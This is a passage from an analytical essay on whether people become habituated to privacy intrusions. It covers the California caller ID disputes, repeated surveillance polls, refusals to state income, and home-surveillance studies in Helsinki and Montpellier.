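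The default also determines what happens to customers who never choose. On 17 June 1992, the California Public Utilities Commission (1992) approved caller ID and gave every customer a free choice between the two kinds of blocking. Customers who did not choose would get per-call blocking if their number was in the directory and per-line blocking if it was unlisted. The commission reasoned that customers with unlisted numbers already paid every month to keep them private. The telephone companies objected to this default and held back the service for four years.

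The FCC disagreed with California. In March 1994 it made per-call blocking the national rule for interstate calls and rejected per-line blocking as unfair to the people receiving calls. In May 1995 it let customers choose per-line blocking in states that offered it, but overrode California's default for unlisted numbers. It found that a line could not have one default for local calls and another for interstate calls. It also said there was no evidence that people with unlisted numbers wanted them hidden on every call, and that widespread blocking was hurting sales of caller ID.

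California sued the FCC and lost. In *The People of the State of California v. Federal Communications Commission* (1996), Judge Alarcon of the Ninth Circuit held that the FCC had acted reasonably and that the federal constitution does not protect a telephone number. The Justice Department argued in its brief to the Supreme Court that callers who used neither kind of blocking had waived any right they might have, an inference Pellegrini had refused to draw six years earlier. On 20 May 1996 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Unlisted Lines Won't Get Automatic Caller ID Block*, California's lawyers had told the Court that many people with unlisted numbers did not know they could block them.

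### What Californians did when someone asked them

California's regulators could no longer set the default, but they could still make the phone companies explain the choice to customers. The campaign cost over $30 million and included television advertisements, a letter to every customer and material in 21 languages. Beth Givens of the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a consumer group, reported in *Caller ID* (1996) that 74% of Californians surveyed after three months knew about caller ID and 67% knew they could block their numbers. Pacific Bell, the state's largest telephone company, received more replies than it could process in time, so the launch was delayed from June to July 1996.

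Estimates of how many people blocked their numbers vary. The Los Angeles Times editorial *FCC Dials a Wrong Number* says that about half of California's 14 million residential customers asked for blocking, and that nearly 90% of those, or more than six million, wanted it on every call. *State's Launch of Caller ID Is Expected to Be Delayed Again*, in the same newspaper, gives a more cautious estimate from activists and company executives that at least three million of Pacific Bell's ten million customers had asked to hide their numbers. The higher estimate looks closer to the truth, since the newspaper reported a few years later that nearly half of Pacific Bell's customers were blocking their numbers.

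For comparison, the journalist Joe Clark reports that when the telephone company in Alberta, Canada, first offered caller ID, no more than 0.2% of its customers ever used per-call blocking and 0.04% used per-line blocking. If Californians had chosen per-line blocking at Alberta's rate, fewer than 6,000 households would have had it. The campaign alone can't explain such a large difference. Between 40% and 50% of Californians had unlisted numbers, so they were probably more private to begin with. Still, the default in both places was to reveal the caller's number. A default seems to determine what most people do when nobody draws attention to it, but to matter much less when a company has to write to every customer and ask what they want.

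The responses are also evidence against the FCC's guess about what people wanted. Pacific Bell later drew up a list of nearly two million customers who had per-line blocking even though their numbers were in the telephone directory. Anyone could look these people up, but they still did not want everyone they called to see their number. This makes sense on Nissenbaum's account, because a shop or a former husband can't learn from a directory entry who has just called.

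Givens also describes how people reacted when the campaign told them that blocking did not work on calls to toll-free 800 numbers, which used a separate, older system to identify callers. Most had not known that businesses could see their numbers on these calls, and many rang the regulator and consumer groups to express their outrage. The older system was more intrusive than caller ID because callers could not switch it off, but it had attracted far less opposition, as Diamantis would predict for a change that companies make quietly. These callers had been silent because they didn't know about the practice, not because they had got used to it or given up fighting it.

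### What ended the opposition

Caller ID clearly became ordinary partly because it benefited subscribers directly. In a Bell Atlantic survey that Lee cites, 73% of subscribers said they had chosen it to deal with abusive calls, and 60% said they wanted it for managing their calls. New Jersey Bell reported that requests to trace calls fell by 49% in one county over six months and by 18% across the state. Those declines are only limited evidence of a benefit, because subscribers who could already see a caller's number had less reason to request a trace, even if the abusive calls continued.

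But experience with caller ID can't explain why the opposition faded when it did, because most states approved the service when hardly anybody had it. Pacific Bell executives expected only 8% of customers to buy it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Caller ID*, and use was still fairly low in most of the country in May 1996. Ten years after the launch, Bell Atlantic's *Caller ID Marks 10th Birthday* reported 2.6 million subscribers, including nearly a third of its customers in West Virginia, which the company singled out as exceptional.

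Free blocking was probably more important. The ACLU had asked Congress only for a law that let callers hide their numbers, not for a ban, and the largest group in the Harris poll wanted the same thing. Maryland's regulators ordered free per-call blocking in November 1990, a year after the service began there, and New Jersey's regulators approved a similar deal in 1993. Once callers everywhere could dial *67 to hide their numbers, the opponents had most of what they had asked for. People who accepted this settlement had not necessarily changed their minds.

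The federal override changed the default in one state, but there is little sign that it changed anyone's opinion. Telemarketing probably did, and many people came to see caller ID as a defence against sales calls. Opponents had warned that it would do the reverse, by helping businesses compile lists of people to ring.

### The hidden number becomes the suspicious one

Callers' anonymity revealed nothing about them when every call was anonymous, but once most numbers were visible, people had reason to suspect that a caller who hid theirs was selling something or up to no good. Worthy anticipated this in 1990, when she told an industry audience that a blocked call would show up as a "P" on the display and that people worried about harassment could take this as a warning.

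Pacific Bell made use of this suspicion. Caller ID was worth little to subscribers if half the calls they received showed no number, so in November 1996 the company began urging customers to unblock their lines. The Los Angeles Times' *Call Your Mother* (1996) quotes an advertisement warning them that "Even your mother won't know it's you". According to a draft of the California Public Utilities Commission's *Final Opinion on Pacific Bell's Marketing Practices and Strategies* (2001), only 2% of customers had bought caller ID in 1996, and the company wanted to reach 30% in 1999, partly by persuading people to give up per-line blocking. It hired a telemarketing firm to "downgrade" nearly two million customers, and the firm's callers told them the change was an "upgrade". The callers reached 278,010 customers and switched about 107,000 before complaints led Pacific Bell to suspend the contract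 and ask those customers what they really wanted.

In September 2001 the California Public Utilities Commission fined the company $25.55 million for this and other misleading marketing. The commission's *Order Granting Limited Rehearing and Modifying Decision 01-09-058* (2002) shortened the period that the penalty covered.

Pacific Bell also began to sell anonymous call rejection, which turned blocked calls away before the telephone rang. According to the Los Angeles Times' *PacBell's Controversial Blocking Service to Begin*, callers would hear a recording telling them to dial *82 and reveal their number, or else use a payphone or pay for an operator. Smith had called much the same alternatives absurd. A consumer group argued that the service punished people for protecting their privacy. The commission disagreed, reasoning that people who answer calls have a privacy interest in not being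 disturbed and that nobody has a right to make anonymous calls to people who don't want them. That position is reasonable, but it shifted the burden of protecting privacy onto the caller. Customers who unblocked their lines after a few rejected calls may have minded revealing their numbers as much as ever, so a fall in blocking would not be good evidence that people had got used to caller ID.

Many people wanted such services. Verizon, formerly Bell Atlantic, later reported that its version had stopped more than 510 million unidentified calls in a year for nearly one million subscribers, an average of more than 500 each, or well over one a day.

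Once people trusted caller ID, fraudsters had a reason to fake it. Internet telephony made it cheap to "spoof" a call, or send a false number, so that a fraudster could appear to be ringing from the victim's bank. Congress responded with the Truth in Caller ID Act, which became law in December 2010 and prohibits sending misleading caller ID information with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain anything of value. In the TRACED Act of 2019, Congress told the FCC to make telephone companies authenticate numbers. The caller's company now vouches for the number with a digital signature, which the recipient's company checks, although the system doesn't work on older parts of the network.

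The law at first protected callers whose numbers appeared without their consent. Twenty years later, it also protected recipients who relied on those numbers being genuine. The 2010 Act expressly leaves it legal for callers to block their numbers, though the people they call may still refuse to answer.

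## Are people less worried about privacy than they used to be?

People who had got used to losing their privacy would presumably tell pollsters that they worried about it less. When American and British pollsters have asked the same question over the years, they have usually found that people worried more than before, or about as much. The biggest exception came after the terrorist attacks of September 2001, when Americans suddenly became much more willing to accept government surveillance.

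### Rising concern from 1978 to 2000

The longest series of surveys begins with Alan Westin, from whom Castro and McQuinn took the term "privacy fundamentalists". Goetzen, Dooley and Redmiles (2021), in *Ctrl-Shift*, report that 64% of Americans in Westin's 1978 national survey were concerned about threats to privacy, and that this had risen to 84% by 1995. The 1978 figure was already higher than in earlier, smaller surveys, and Westin attributed the increase to revelations such as Watergate. Most people in the 1978 survey had never felt that anyone had invaded their own privacy, so they were probably worried about things they had read or heard.

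Later reviews of the polls found the same trend. According to Goetzen and colleagues, Katz and Tassone (1990) found that concern grew during the 1980s and that Americans expected privacy to become a bigger problem. Best, Krueger and Ladewig (2006) found that concern grew again between 1990 and 2000, and faster once the internet became popular in the mid-1990s.

Corning and Singer reviewed over 100 polls for the US National Research Council in *Public Opinion Data on U.S. Attitudes Toward Government Counterterrorism Efforts*. They report that pollsters repeatedly asked Americans during the 1990s how concerned they were about threats to their personal privacy. By the end of the decade, about nine in ten people answered "very" or "somewhat". Pollsters stopped asking after September 2001, presumably because nearly everyone already said they were concerned. Although concern could hardly have risen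 further on this question, it could have fallen a lot.

However, it is easy to tell a pollster that you are somewhat concerned. The question also doesn't name any particular practice, and people in 1978 can't have been thinking of the same threats as people in 1995. Suppose a woman worried about credit bureaus in 1978, stopped minding them during the 1980s, and by 1995 worried about strangers reading her email. She would count as concerned in both years, even though she had got used to credit bureaus. General questions like this can show that people still care about privacy, but not whether they have got used to a particular intrusion.

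Westin also combined several questions into indexes that sorted the public into fundamentalists, pragmatists and the unconcerned. These indexes are less useful for tracking trends because the questions changed from survey to survey.

### Government surveillance after September 2001

Questions about specific kinds of surveillance are a better test. A week after the attacks, the polling company Harris Interactive read people a list of powers the police might use against suspected terrorists, and told them these powers would also affect civil liberties. It asked whether they favoured or opposed each one, and repeated much of the list seven times by July 2006. The table shows the share in favour on four of the eight dates, using results from Corning and Singer.

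| Power | Sept 2001 | Feb 2004 | June 2005 | July 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition to look for suspected terrorists at public events and elsewhere | 86% | 80% | – | – |
| Closer monitoring of bank and credit card transactions | 81% | 64% | 62% | 61% |
| More cameras on streets and in public places | 63% | 61% | 59% | 70% |
| Monitoring of chat rooms and other internet forums | 63% | 50% | 57% | 62% |
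| More monitoring of mobile phones and email | 54% | 36% | 37% | 52% |

Support for every power in the table was lower in February 2004 than just after the attacks. If people had been getting used to surveillance, support should have grown as the new measures became familiar. Most of the recovery came after July 2005, when terrorists bombed the London Underground and camera footage helped to identify them. Support for street cameras stayed at around 60% for over three years, then rose from 59% to 67% between June 2005 and February 2006. That looks more like a reaction to the bombings than people gradually ceasing to object.

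Americans became more willing to trade freedom for security after the September 11 attacks, and this change only partly faded. In May 2001, 33% said they would give up some personal freedom to reduce the threat of terrorism. The figure jumped to 71% after the attacks and was still 54% in May 2006. According to Goetzen and colleagues, Best, Krueger and Ladewig concluded that support for giving up civil liberties had returned to roughly its earlier level, but on this question it was still 21 points higher. Corning and Singer suggest that the attacks may have permanently changed how far Americans insist on their usual freedoms. This is some of the best survey evidence that a norm moved towards accepting more intrusion, although a sudden jump followed by a partial decline is the reverse of what habituation would produce.

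Many Americans also didn't think the surveillance affected them. In four Harris polls from 2004 to 2006, 57% to 64% said that anti-terrorism programmes had taken away little or none of their own privacy. They can't have got used to surveillance that they didn't believe was happening to them.

### The difference one word makes

Small changes in a question's wording can affect the answers more than several years of events. In August 2002 and December 2006, the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked half its sample about letting the government monitor "your" phone calls and emails, and asked the other half the same question without the word "your". Corning and Singer report that 22% were in favour in both years when the question included "your", compared with 33% in 2002 and 34% in 2006 when it did not. For credit card purchases, the gap was 11 points in 2002 and 16 points in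 2006.

Support for a surveillance programme in polls also depends on how the question describes it. In May 2006 the press revealed that the National Security Agency had been collecting records of ordinary Americans' phone calls. Four polls that month found support ranging from 43% to 63%. The highest figure came from a question that mentioned terrorism twice and included an assurance that nobody was listening to the calls. If the lowest result had come from a poll taken a year before the highest, a reader could easily have concluded that the public had got used to the programme.

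Differences between polls on police facial recognition don't necessarily show that attitudes have changed, because the polls often ask different questions. *Most Americans Distrust Companies Using Facial Recognition Technology* (Vanian, 2019) reported Pew's finding that 59% of Americans thought it acceptable for the police to use the technology to assess security threats in public. In November 2021, according to ID Tech Wire, 46% of 10,260 adults told Pew that widespread police use would be a good idea. Acceptance may have fallen, but the second question was about widespread use, and another 27% said they weren't sure. Route Fifty's *More than Half of Americans Trust Law Enforcement to Use Facial Recognition* (2019) described an "upward trend" in Americans' comfort with face-scanning, but it compared Pew's result with a different survey from the previous year.

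The British government publication *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* mentions that about 70% of the public supported police use in a 2019 survey, and that 91% thought it was beneficial in a more recent one. These figures don't show that support rose by 21 points, because a person can see the benefit of a technology without supporting its use. None of these pairs of polls is good evidence about whether people get used to privacy violations.

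### Pew's questions from 2019 to 2023

Pew asked several of the same questions about data collection in 2019 and 2023, which makes for a fairer comparison. It surveyed about 4,300 adults the first time (CU Times, 2019) and 5,101 the second (Pew Research Center). The share who were very or somewhat concerned about how companies used their data was nearly 80% in 2019 (Abril, *Americans to Companies*, 2019) and 81% in 2023. Over the same period, concern about the government's use of data rose from 64% to 71% (Pew Research Center).

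The rise in concern about the government came from Republicans and people who lean towards the party, among whom it went from 63% to 77%. Democrats' views did not change significantly. A Republican was president in 2019 and a Democrat in 2023. Many Republicans probably trusted the new administration less, and might have been as relaxed as before about giving the same data to one they trusted. On Nissenbaum's account of privacy, this is quite reasonable, because the recipient of the data had changed even though the survey question was the same.

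The share of people who said they had little or no control over the data companies collected fell from 81% to 73% in 2023. But the share who said they understood little or nothing of what companies did with that data rose from 59% to 67%. Perhaps new privacy settings made people feel more in control without helping them understand much about where their data went.

Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Attitudes About Privacy, Security and Surveillance*, published in 2015, found that only half the public said they had "not much" or no control over the data collected about them. The jump from 50% to 81% in four years may come largely from a change in wording, because the earlier question described a typical day of phoning, shopping and browsing and asked about data collection in general.

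Pew Research Center also asked in 2023 how people felt about managing their privacy online. Only 29% said privacy was not that big a deal to them, while 61% doubted that anything they did would make a difference. These figures come from a single survey, so they can't show a change over time, but they fit people feeling resigned to privacy violations better than people having got used to them.

Goetzen and colleagues surveyed Americans in June 2019, in May and June 2020, and in June 2021, and received 6,676 responses. They asked whether four uses of data were acceptable. After the pandemic began, people became less willing to let the government collect data about all Americans to look for potential terrorists. They became more willing to let medical researchers use data from fitness trackers, and to let others use social media data to detect mental health problems and intervene. All three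 changes lasted into 2021. By then people had also become less willing than in 2019 to let DNA testing companies share customers' genetic data with the police.

People accepted the two medical uses more as time went on, and they may have done so because they got used to them. But a pandemic also gives people a good reason to value medical research, which could have changed their minds without any habituation. These surveys do rule out a general loss of interest in privacy, since acceptance rose for some uses while it fell for others.

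### People who would not state their income

Opinion polls miss some of the people who care most about privacy, because those people refuse to take part. Corning and Singer cite a 2006 estimate that the average response rate in 20 national media polls was 22%. They expect polls to understate concern as a result, but they can't measure by how much.

Goldfarb and Tucker (2012), in *Shifts in Privacy Concerns*, avoided part of this problem by studying what people refused to reveal once they had started a survey. They used over three million responses to online surveys that a market research company had collected between 2001 and 2008. Each survey began with questions about a type of product, such as health insurance or detergent, and ended by asking people their age, gender, internet use, postcode and income. The income question stayed the same throughout, and people could choose "Prefer not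 to say". About 15% did so on average, while fewer than 0.5% refused to answer any of the other questions about themselves.

Goldfarb and Tucker found that the share of people refusing to state their income rose by 1.3 percentage points a year, after adjusting for gender, county, time of year, and type of website and product. Over seven years this adds up to about nine points, a large change given that 15% of people refused on average.

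Older people refused more often. A 45-year-old was 4.6 percentage points more likely to refuse than a 25-year-old. Refusals rose at every age, but faster among older people, so the gap widened. The estimates imply a rise of about 0.8 points a year at age 25 and 1.9 points at age 65.

Goldfarb and Tucker considered whether people had become more guarded as they learned how the internet worked. They rejected this explanation because the people who spent the most time online were the most likely to reveal their income, and this did not change over the period. Refusals rose as the internet took up more of everyone's life, whereas they should have fallen if exposure had been making people more open. The openness of the heaviest users might still seem to support habituation, but people who don't mind revealing things may also enjoy spending time online.

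Their explanation was that people had come to see privacy as relevant in more settings. Most people were already careful about their health and money. If they were starting to be as careful about everything else, refusals should have risen fastest in surveys about groceries, films or games. In 2001, people were about 2.4 points less likely to refuse in these impersonal surveys than in surveys about health or finance. The difference shrank by about 0.3 points a year, enough to eliminate it in about eight years. The change was sharpest among older people, which helps explain why the age gap widened.

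Goldfarb and Tucker estimate that this explanation accounts for only 24% of the trend, and acknowledge that the rest might partly reflect changes in who was online or who answered surveys. Refusals also rose by about one point a year in the surveys about health and finance, where their theory predicts less change. Something else must have made people more guarded there, or more guarded people must have joined the sample.

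Clicking "Prefer not to say" also takes almost as little effort as telling a pollster that you're concerned, so it doesn't show that people would have paid for privacy or given up a useful service. Still, companies collected far more data in 2008 than in 2001, and people of every age had become less willing to answer the same question. They probably weren't getting used to giving up their personal information.

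### The 1940 census and the published tax lists

Americans refused to report their incomes on a much larger scale long before the internet. The 1940 census was the first to ask about wages, and newspapers and some Republican politicians attacked the question as snooping. The Census Bureau responded by letting people write the amount on a form and seal it in an envelope. Refusing to answer was a crime punishable by a fine of up to $100 and up to 60 days in prison, but the bureau did not enforce the law.

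*Demand for Privacy from the U.S. Government* (Cullen and Nicholas, 2026) studied nearly 25 million wage earners aged 25 to 65 and found that 5.1% of them, about 1.2 million people, did not reveal their income. It counted both blanks and zeros as refusals, because these people had already said they earned a wage. Some of the zeros may have been honest, though, since the question asked about 1939 and some people could have been unemployed that year and found a job in early 1940. Among people who worked full-time throughout 1939, 3.7% gave no income, which is probably a safer estimate of the refusal rate.

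The difference between this figure and the 15% in Goldfarb and Tucker's surveys doesn't show that Americans had become three times as private. The census was compulsory and an official usually asked the question in person, whereas the online surveys were voluntary and had a button for refusing to answer.

But Cullen and Nicholas also found a way to compare people who had experienced an earlier loss of privacy with people who hadn't. Under a short-lived law of 1924, newspapers in some cities printed the names, addresses and tax payments of high earners. Local tax offices disagreed about what the law required, so it was partly luck whether a city's newspapers got the lists. The *Boston Post* used them to infer that Louis Brandeis, the Supreme Court justice who had co-written "The Right to Privacy" in 1890, had an income of around $55,000.

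Fifteen years after the lists first appeared, people in counties where those newspapers circulated were more likely to withhold their income from the census. The difference appeared among those old enough to have seen the lists, particularly college graduates, who were more likely to read newspapers. Younger people showed hardly any difference. This is close to the opposite of getting used to a privacy violation. But the violation was brief, and people might have reacted differently if newspapers had printed the lists every year until 1940.

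The people who withheld their incomes seem to have been thinking more about their neighbours than about the state. People were more likely to withhold them in counties with greater inequality, and when their housing wealth differed from that of the census taker, who often lived nearby. Residents of counties that voted Republican were not noticeably more likely to do so, even though Republicans had led the opposition to the question. As with caller ID, people cared about who would receive the information.

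### Age and generation

Many people argue that young people don't care about privacy, so society will stop caring as they replace their elders. This argument works only if young people are less private in general and stay that way as they age.

How guarded young people are about their privacy seems to depend on who is collecting the information. The younger people in Goldfarb and Tucker's surveys were more willing to tell a market research company their income, but young Americans are more suspicious of the government. Pew Research Center reported in 2015 that 24% of adults under 50 approved of the government collecting telephone and internet data to fight terrorism, compared with 42% of those aged 50 and over. In 2023, Pew found that 57% of adults under 30 thought it acceptable for the police to obtain footage from people's home cameras during a criminal investigation, compared with 88%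 of those aged 65 and over. ID Tech Wire reports that people under 30 were more likely to call widespread police use of facial recognition a bad idea than a good one, while most people over 50 called it a good idea.

A gap between young and old in a single survey can also have two different causes. Older people may refuse to state their income because they grew up in a more private time, in which case refusals should decline as that generation dies. Or people may become more private as they age and acquire savings, careers and families, in which case today's 25-year-olds will become just as guarded.

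Goldfarb and Tucker's data allow a partial test of whether each generation is simply more open than the last, because they cover people of the same age in different years. People who were 40 in 2008 were born seven years later than people who were 40 in 2001, but they refused more often. Ageing can't explain this, since both groups were the same age. Something affected people of all ages during those years, either a real change in attitudes or a change in who was answering. Eight years is too short to tell how the youngest people in the surveys will behave when they are 60, but there was no sign of them bringing refusals down.

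### Concern about AI

The newest repeated survey questions are about AI. Two British research institutes, the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute, surveyed over 4,000 adults in Britain in November 2022 and published the results in *How do people feel about AI?* (2023). They ran a second survey, of 3,513 people across the UK, in late 2024. Participants in each survey said how beneficial and how concerning they found particular uses of AI, and six of these uses appeared in both.

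*How do people feel about AI?*, the Ada Lovelace Institute's report on the second survey, shows that concern rose for all six uses of AI. The share of people concerned about AI assessing eligibility for welfare benefits rose from 44% to 59%, and the share concerned about police facial recognition rose to 39%. Views on how beneficial these uses are stayed about the same, except that people saw slightly more benefit in police facial recognition, which 91% called beneficial in the second survey.

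The institutes also subtracted each person's level of concern from the level of benefit they saw. In the first survey, benefit outweighed concern for five of the six uses, all except driverless cars. In the second, it did so for only three: detecting cancer risk, police facial recognition and assessing loan applicants. Even for facial recognition, the average score fell slightly, from 1.23 to 1.17. The share of people who said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62% to 72%.

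These comparisons are less reliable because the second survey added Northern Ireland and deliberately included more people from some groups. The institutes weighted the results to correct for this but describe the comparisons as indicative. Still, a 15-point rise is probably too large to be explained by the change in sample alone.

The rise in concern about welfare assessments probably doesn't come from experience. Only 18% of people in the second survey had heard of AI being used for this purpose, and awareness had not increased significantly since the first. Most respondents must have been reacting to the survey's description, and perhaps concern rose because their opinion of AI in general had got worse. They worried more about officials relying too heavily on the technology, and about it ignoring individual circumstances, than about privacy. Privacy was a bigger concern with facial recognition,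 where 56% worried about the technology gathering and sharing personal information.

Americans have had more direct experience of AI, and they too have become more worried. In June 2026, Pew Research Center found that 52% of 3,488 adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. About half of American adults used chatbots by February 2026, and about a quarter used them every day, according to Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Their concern extends to jobs and much else, but privacy is probably a large part of it, since 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure, according to Pew's *Americans largely think AI will make their personal information less secure* (2026). In Britain, anxiety about technology in general has reached a record level, according to Ipsos' *Britain's tech anxiety reaches record levels as public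 scepticism grows* (2026).

### What habituation would look like in a survey

If people were getting used to a practice, polls that repeated the same question should show objection falling gradually as the practice spread. Objection should fall most among the people who encountered the practice most often, and it should stay low without new safeguards or a terrorist attack to make the practice more acceptable.

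None of these surveys shows that pattern. Support for street cameras rose, but only after the London bombings. Willingness to give up freedom for security stayed well above its earlier level, but it had been falling since 2001. Concern about companies' use of data stayed near 80% while the companies collected more of it, which could mean that people were resigned or that they were still objecting as actively as ever. Studies that follow the same people over time are better suited to telling these apart than polls that question different people each time, which can't do so.

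The choice of which questions to repeat also biases the polls. Pollsters ask about practices that are new or in the news, and drop the question when the controversy ends. Harris stopped asking about facial recognition in 2004, when 80% still supported it, and so missed the years when the technology became common. Pollsters today have little reason to ask people whether they mind that their number appears when they ring someone. A long series of polls is therefore least likely to cover the practices that people have got most used to. The surveys are good evidence that people still care about privacy in general, but much weaker evidence that they haven't got used to particular losses of it.

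## Does exposure make people accept surveillance, or only stop resisting it?

Two research teams, one in Finland and one in France, put volunteers under constant observation at home and questioned them about it for months. In both studies, most people seem to have got used to being observed, in some sense. But the volunteers in Finland also hid things from the cameras, and some of the students in the French study had got tired of protecting themselves.

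### The Helsinki Privacy Experiment

*Long-term Effects of Ubiquitous Surveillance in the Home* (Oulasvirta, Pihlajamaa and colleagues, 2012) studied ten households that had volunteered to live under surveillance. The researchers installed video cameras with microphones and logged the residents' use of their computers, wireless network, smartphones, televisions, DVD players and shop loyalty cards.

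Twelve people took part. According to CNN, most were in their twenties and half were students, though one was 60. They answered a stress questionnaire every month for a year, and the researchers interviewed them after six and twelve months.

Aalto University's *Study exposes the negative effects of increasing computerized surveillance* (2012) reports that all but one of the participants found the surveillance annoying, worrying or even infuriating. On a standard scale, though, the effects were far less severe than depression or alcoholism. Participants particularly disliked being filmed while naked or having sex. The researchers were surprised that computer logging disturbed participants as much as the cameras did. Antti Oulasvirta, who led the study, thought this was because so much of social life now takes place through computers, where people expect some anonymity.

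Participants also said they would be unhappiest if the footage reached the authorities, their friends or their employers, and some feared that somebody would edit it to misrepresent them. This fits Nissenbaum's account of privacy, since they had agreed to let researchers, but not their employers, watch them. Oulasvirta told CNN that the team could make the surveillance feel less threatening just by telling people who was watching and why.

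All but one of the twelve participants changed their behaviour to keep things from the system. Some gave up a favourite activity, some moved it out of the sensors' reach, and some went to internet cafés so the researchers could not log their searches. Their concern levelled off after about three months, and ten eventually said they had got used to the lack of privacy.

The participants had found ways to keep some of their privacy, so it doesn't follow that privacy "may not be so valuable after all", as CNN concluded. The researchers thought concern had levelled off because people had learned to control what the system recorded. If a woman starts getting changed in the one corner the camera can't see, she has less to worry about, but that doesn't show she would be happy to undress in front of it. An unexpected visitor could also make these arrangements impossible to keep up, and people then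 had to think about the surveillance again.

One of the ten households left the study at six months because its members found the loss of privacy and anonymity unbearable. The sample was self-selected, since the researchers had advertised for volunteers on the internet, and people who hate the idea of cameras in their bedroom presumably didn't reply. Nearly all of the volunteers were still unhappy with the surveillance, which suggests that most other people would be too. Most of the volunteers also adapted to it, but people who would never have volunteered might not.

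### The Montpellier flat

Roques, Vidal and colleagues (2025), in *The paradox of privacy protection*, followed four pairs of students who lived in a flat in Montpellier between 2018 and 2022, one pair per academic year. The flat had more than 70 sensors, which recorded movement, energy use and the students' interactions with objects around them. The students paid no rent or bills, and they could stop the data transmission in an emergency. Researchers interviewed them each month about how they were getting on, and the study draws on 48 of these interviews.

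At first the students tried to manage the surveillance. One, whom the study calls Béa, left parts of the flat unheated despite feeling cold, for fear of what the researchers would think. Another, Flo, did household chores partly because leaving them undone would look bad. When he was alone in the flat during a Covid lockdown, he found the sensors oppressive and went to his family's village for a week to get away from them. The students also asked the researchers for reassurance about what would happen to their data.

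These efforts didn't last. By February 2021 Flo was too tired to keep acting like a perfect human being. The students then began changing how they felt about their situation instead of the situation itself. Some decided that the data was not very sensitive after all, and others that there was no point in worrying about something they couldn't stop. Some forgot about the sensors much of the time.

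Roques and colleagues call the whole process "habituation to surveillance", including what this report calls resignation. The difference is clearest in what two flatmates said in March 2020. Cathy sounded habituated when she said there was no longer anything unusual about being watched, while Dany, who said "our data are collected whatever we do", sounded resigned. Both had stopped protecting themselves, so a researcher who recorded only their behaviour would have classified them the same way.

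Some of the students' worries lasted through all four years of the study. They kept mentioning the number of sensors, their doubts about how people would use the data, and their fear of being judged. This suggests that they gave up protecting themselves before they stopped minding the surveillance, and that some never quite stopped.

This study is even smaller than the Finnish one, and its participants were probably even more tolerant of surveillance. The researchers rejected applicants who scored high on neuroticism, a trait associated with anxiety, then interviewed the rest about their motivation. The eight students they chose lived rent-free and knew exactly what the sensors collected. Roques and colleagues acknowledge that this openness may have helped the students get used to the surveillance. The students were also describing their feelings to members of the team that was watching them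 and housing them for free, so they had some reason to be polite.

### Ceasing to notice

Psychologists originally used "habituation" to mean that an animal or a person responds less and less to a repeated harmless stimulus, which is much simpler than a change of opinion. People who move next to a railway line, for example, stop noticing the trains. Haya, who lived in the Montpellier flat in its last year, similarly said its cameras had become "part of the decor".

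But someone can stop noticing a camera without coming to approve of it, just as neighbours of a railway line may stop hearing the trains and still vote against a second track. If people have only forgotten the surveillance, their discomfort should return when something reminds them of it, such as a visitor asking what the cameras are for. In Helsinki, unexpected visitors had roughly this effect.

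This kind of habituation also requires people to notice the surveillance, and much commercial data collection is invisible. The computer scientist Lorrie Cranor told CNN that when her team studied how advertisers track people online, participants had little idea how much tracking went on and found it "really creepy" when they learned. They had probably been tracked for years, but this had not made them more tolerant of it.

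People may also relax because nothing bad happens. Bob Briscoe, a researcher in communications systems, told CNN that most of us have given up our privacy countless times with no ill effects, and have learned to be complacent. This is close to Castro's explanation of why privacy panics fade. Unlike the railway kind of habituation, it involves changing one's mind based on evidence. Briscoe objects that the evidence is incomplete, because nobody can take back information once it is out, and a future government might use it in unexpected ways. Someone who has shared their location for ten years without trouble therefore has much weaker evidence about the next ten years than about the past ten.

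### When common starts to seem normal

A practice might also become more acceptable simply by becoming common, even to people who have never thought much about it. In *Normality* (2017), the psychologists Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe asked people to estimate the average, ideal or normal amount of various everyday things, such as hours of television watched in a day. The amount people called normal tended to fall between the average and the ideal. So when people call something normal, they seem to be partly describing what happens and partly judging what ought to happen.

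In *Normalizing Surveillance*, Selinger and Rhee (2021) use findings from moral psychology to argue that people will typically come to view surveillance favourably when it is widespread. They think this could start a slippery slope, in which each new form of surveillance makes the next easier to introduce.

Suppose people think a street should ideally have no cameras, but the average street has two. They consider the number halfway between, one, to be normal. If the average rises to ten, the number they consider normal rises to five. A street with five cameras used to look oppressive and now looks ordinary, so a council that wants to install five will probably meet less opposition.

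However, people's ideal in this example is still no cameras, and they would presumably be pleased if someone removed them. Bear and Knobe's result can therefore explain why people stop being shocked by surveillance, but it doesn't show that they come to want it, which would require their ideal to rise along with the average. Selinger and Rhee may be right that this happens too, but to show it we would need evidence from people who have lived through an increase in surveillance, rather than estimates of television viewing.

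### Lower expectations in each generation

Society could also get used to surveillance without anybody changing their mind. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly noticed that each generation of researchers measured the decline of fish stocks from the start of their careers. Each generation saw a modest decline, so nobody appreciated how large the total loss was. Pauly called this "shifting baseline syndrome".

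In 2024, Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan applied the idea to privacy in *How Online Privacy Is Like Fishing*, published on Schneier on Security. They argue that each generation gets used to the level of privacy it grew up with. Their example is Microsoft, which caught state-backed hackers misusing its AI tools, apparently by monitoring its users. Some people objected to calling this spying because, they said, everybody expects cloud companies to monitor their users. Schneier and Raghavan reply that people expect it only because their baseline has shifted. Software used to run on people's own computers and didn't send anyone data about how they used it.

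Baselines could shift even if surveys kept finding the same level of concern. A 25-year-old in 1990 and a 25-year-old today might both say they are "somewhat concerned" and mean that things are somewhat worse than when they were at school. They would give the same answer even though the second had far less privacy than the first. So steady concern in polls is weak evidence against shifting baselines, though it counts against the idea that individuals stop worrying.

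Schneier and Raghavan offer an analogy with fisheries rather than data about people's attitudes. One way to test part of their theory is to compare people who grew up under very different levels of surveillance. Kalmus, Figueiras and Bolin (2025) did this in *The Surveillance Survival Paradox*, using Estonia (under Soviet rule until 1991), Portugal (a dictatorship until 1974) and Sweden (a democracy throughout). In 2020 they surveyed 3,221 internet users born between 1946 and 1953 or between 1988 and 1995. They also interviewed 71 people from the same generations.

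As expected, the older Estonians and Portuguese had more exposure to state surveillance than the older Swedes. Among older respondents, 56% of Estonians and 51% of Portuguese knew or had heard of someone who had to hide their political or religious activities, compared with 21% of Swedes.

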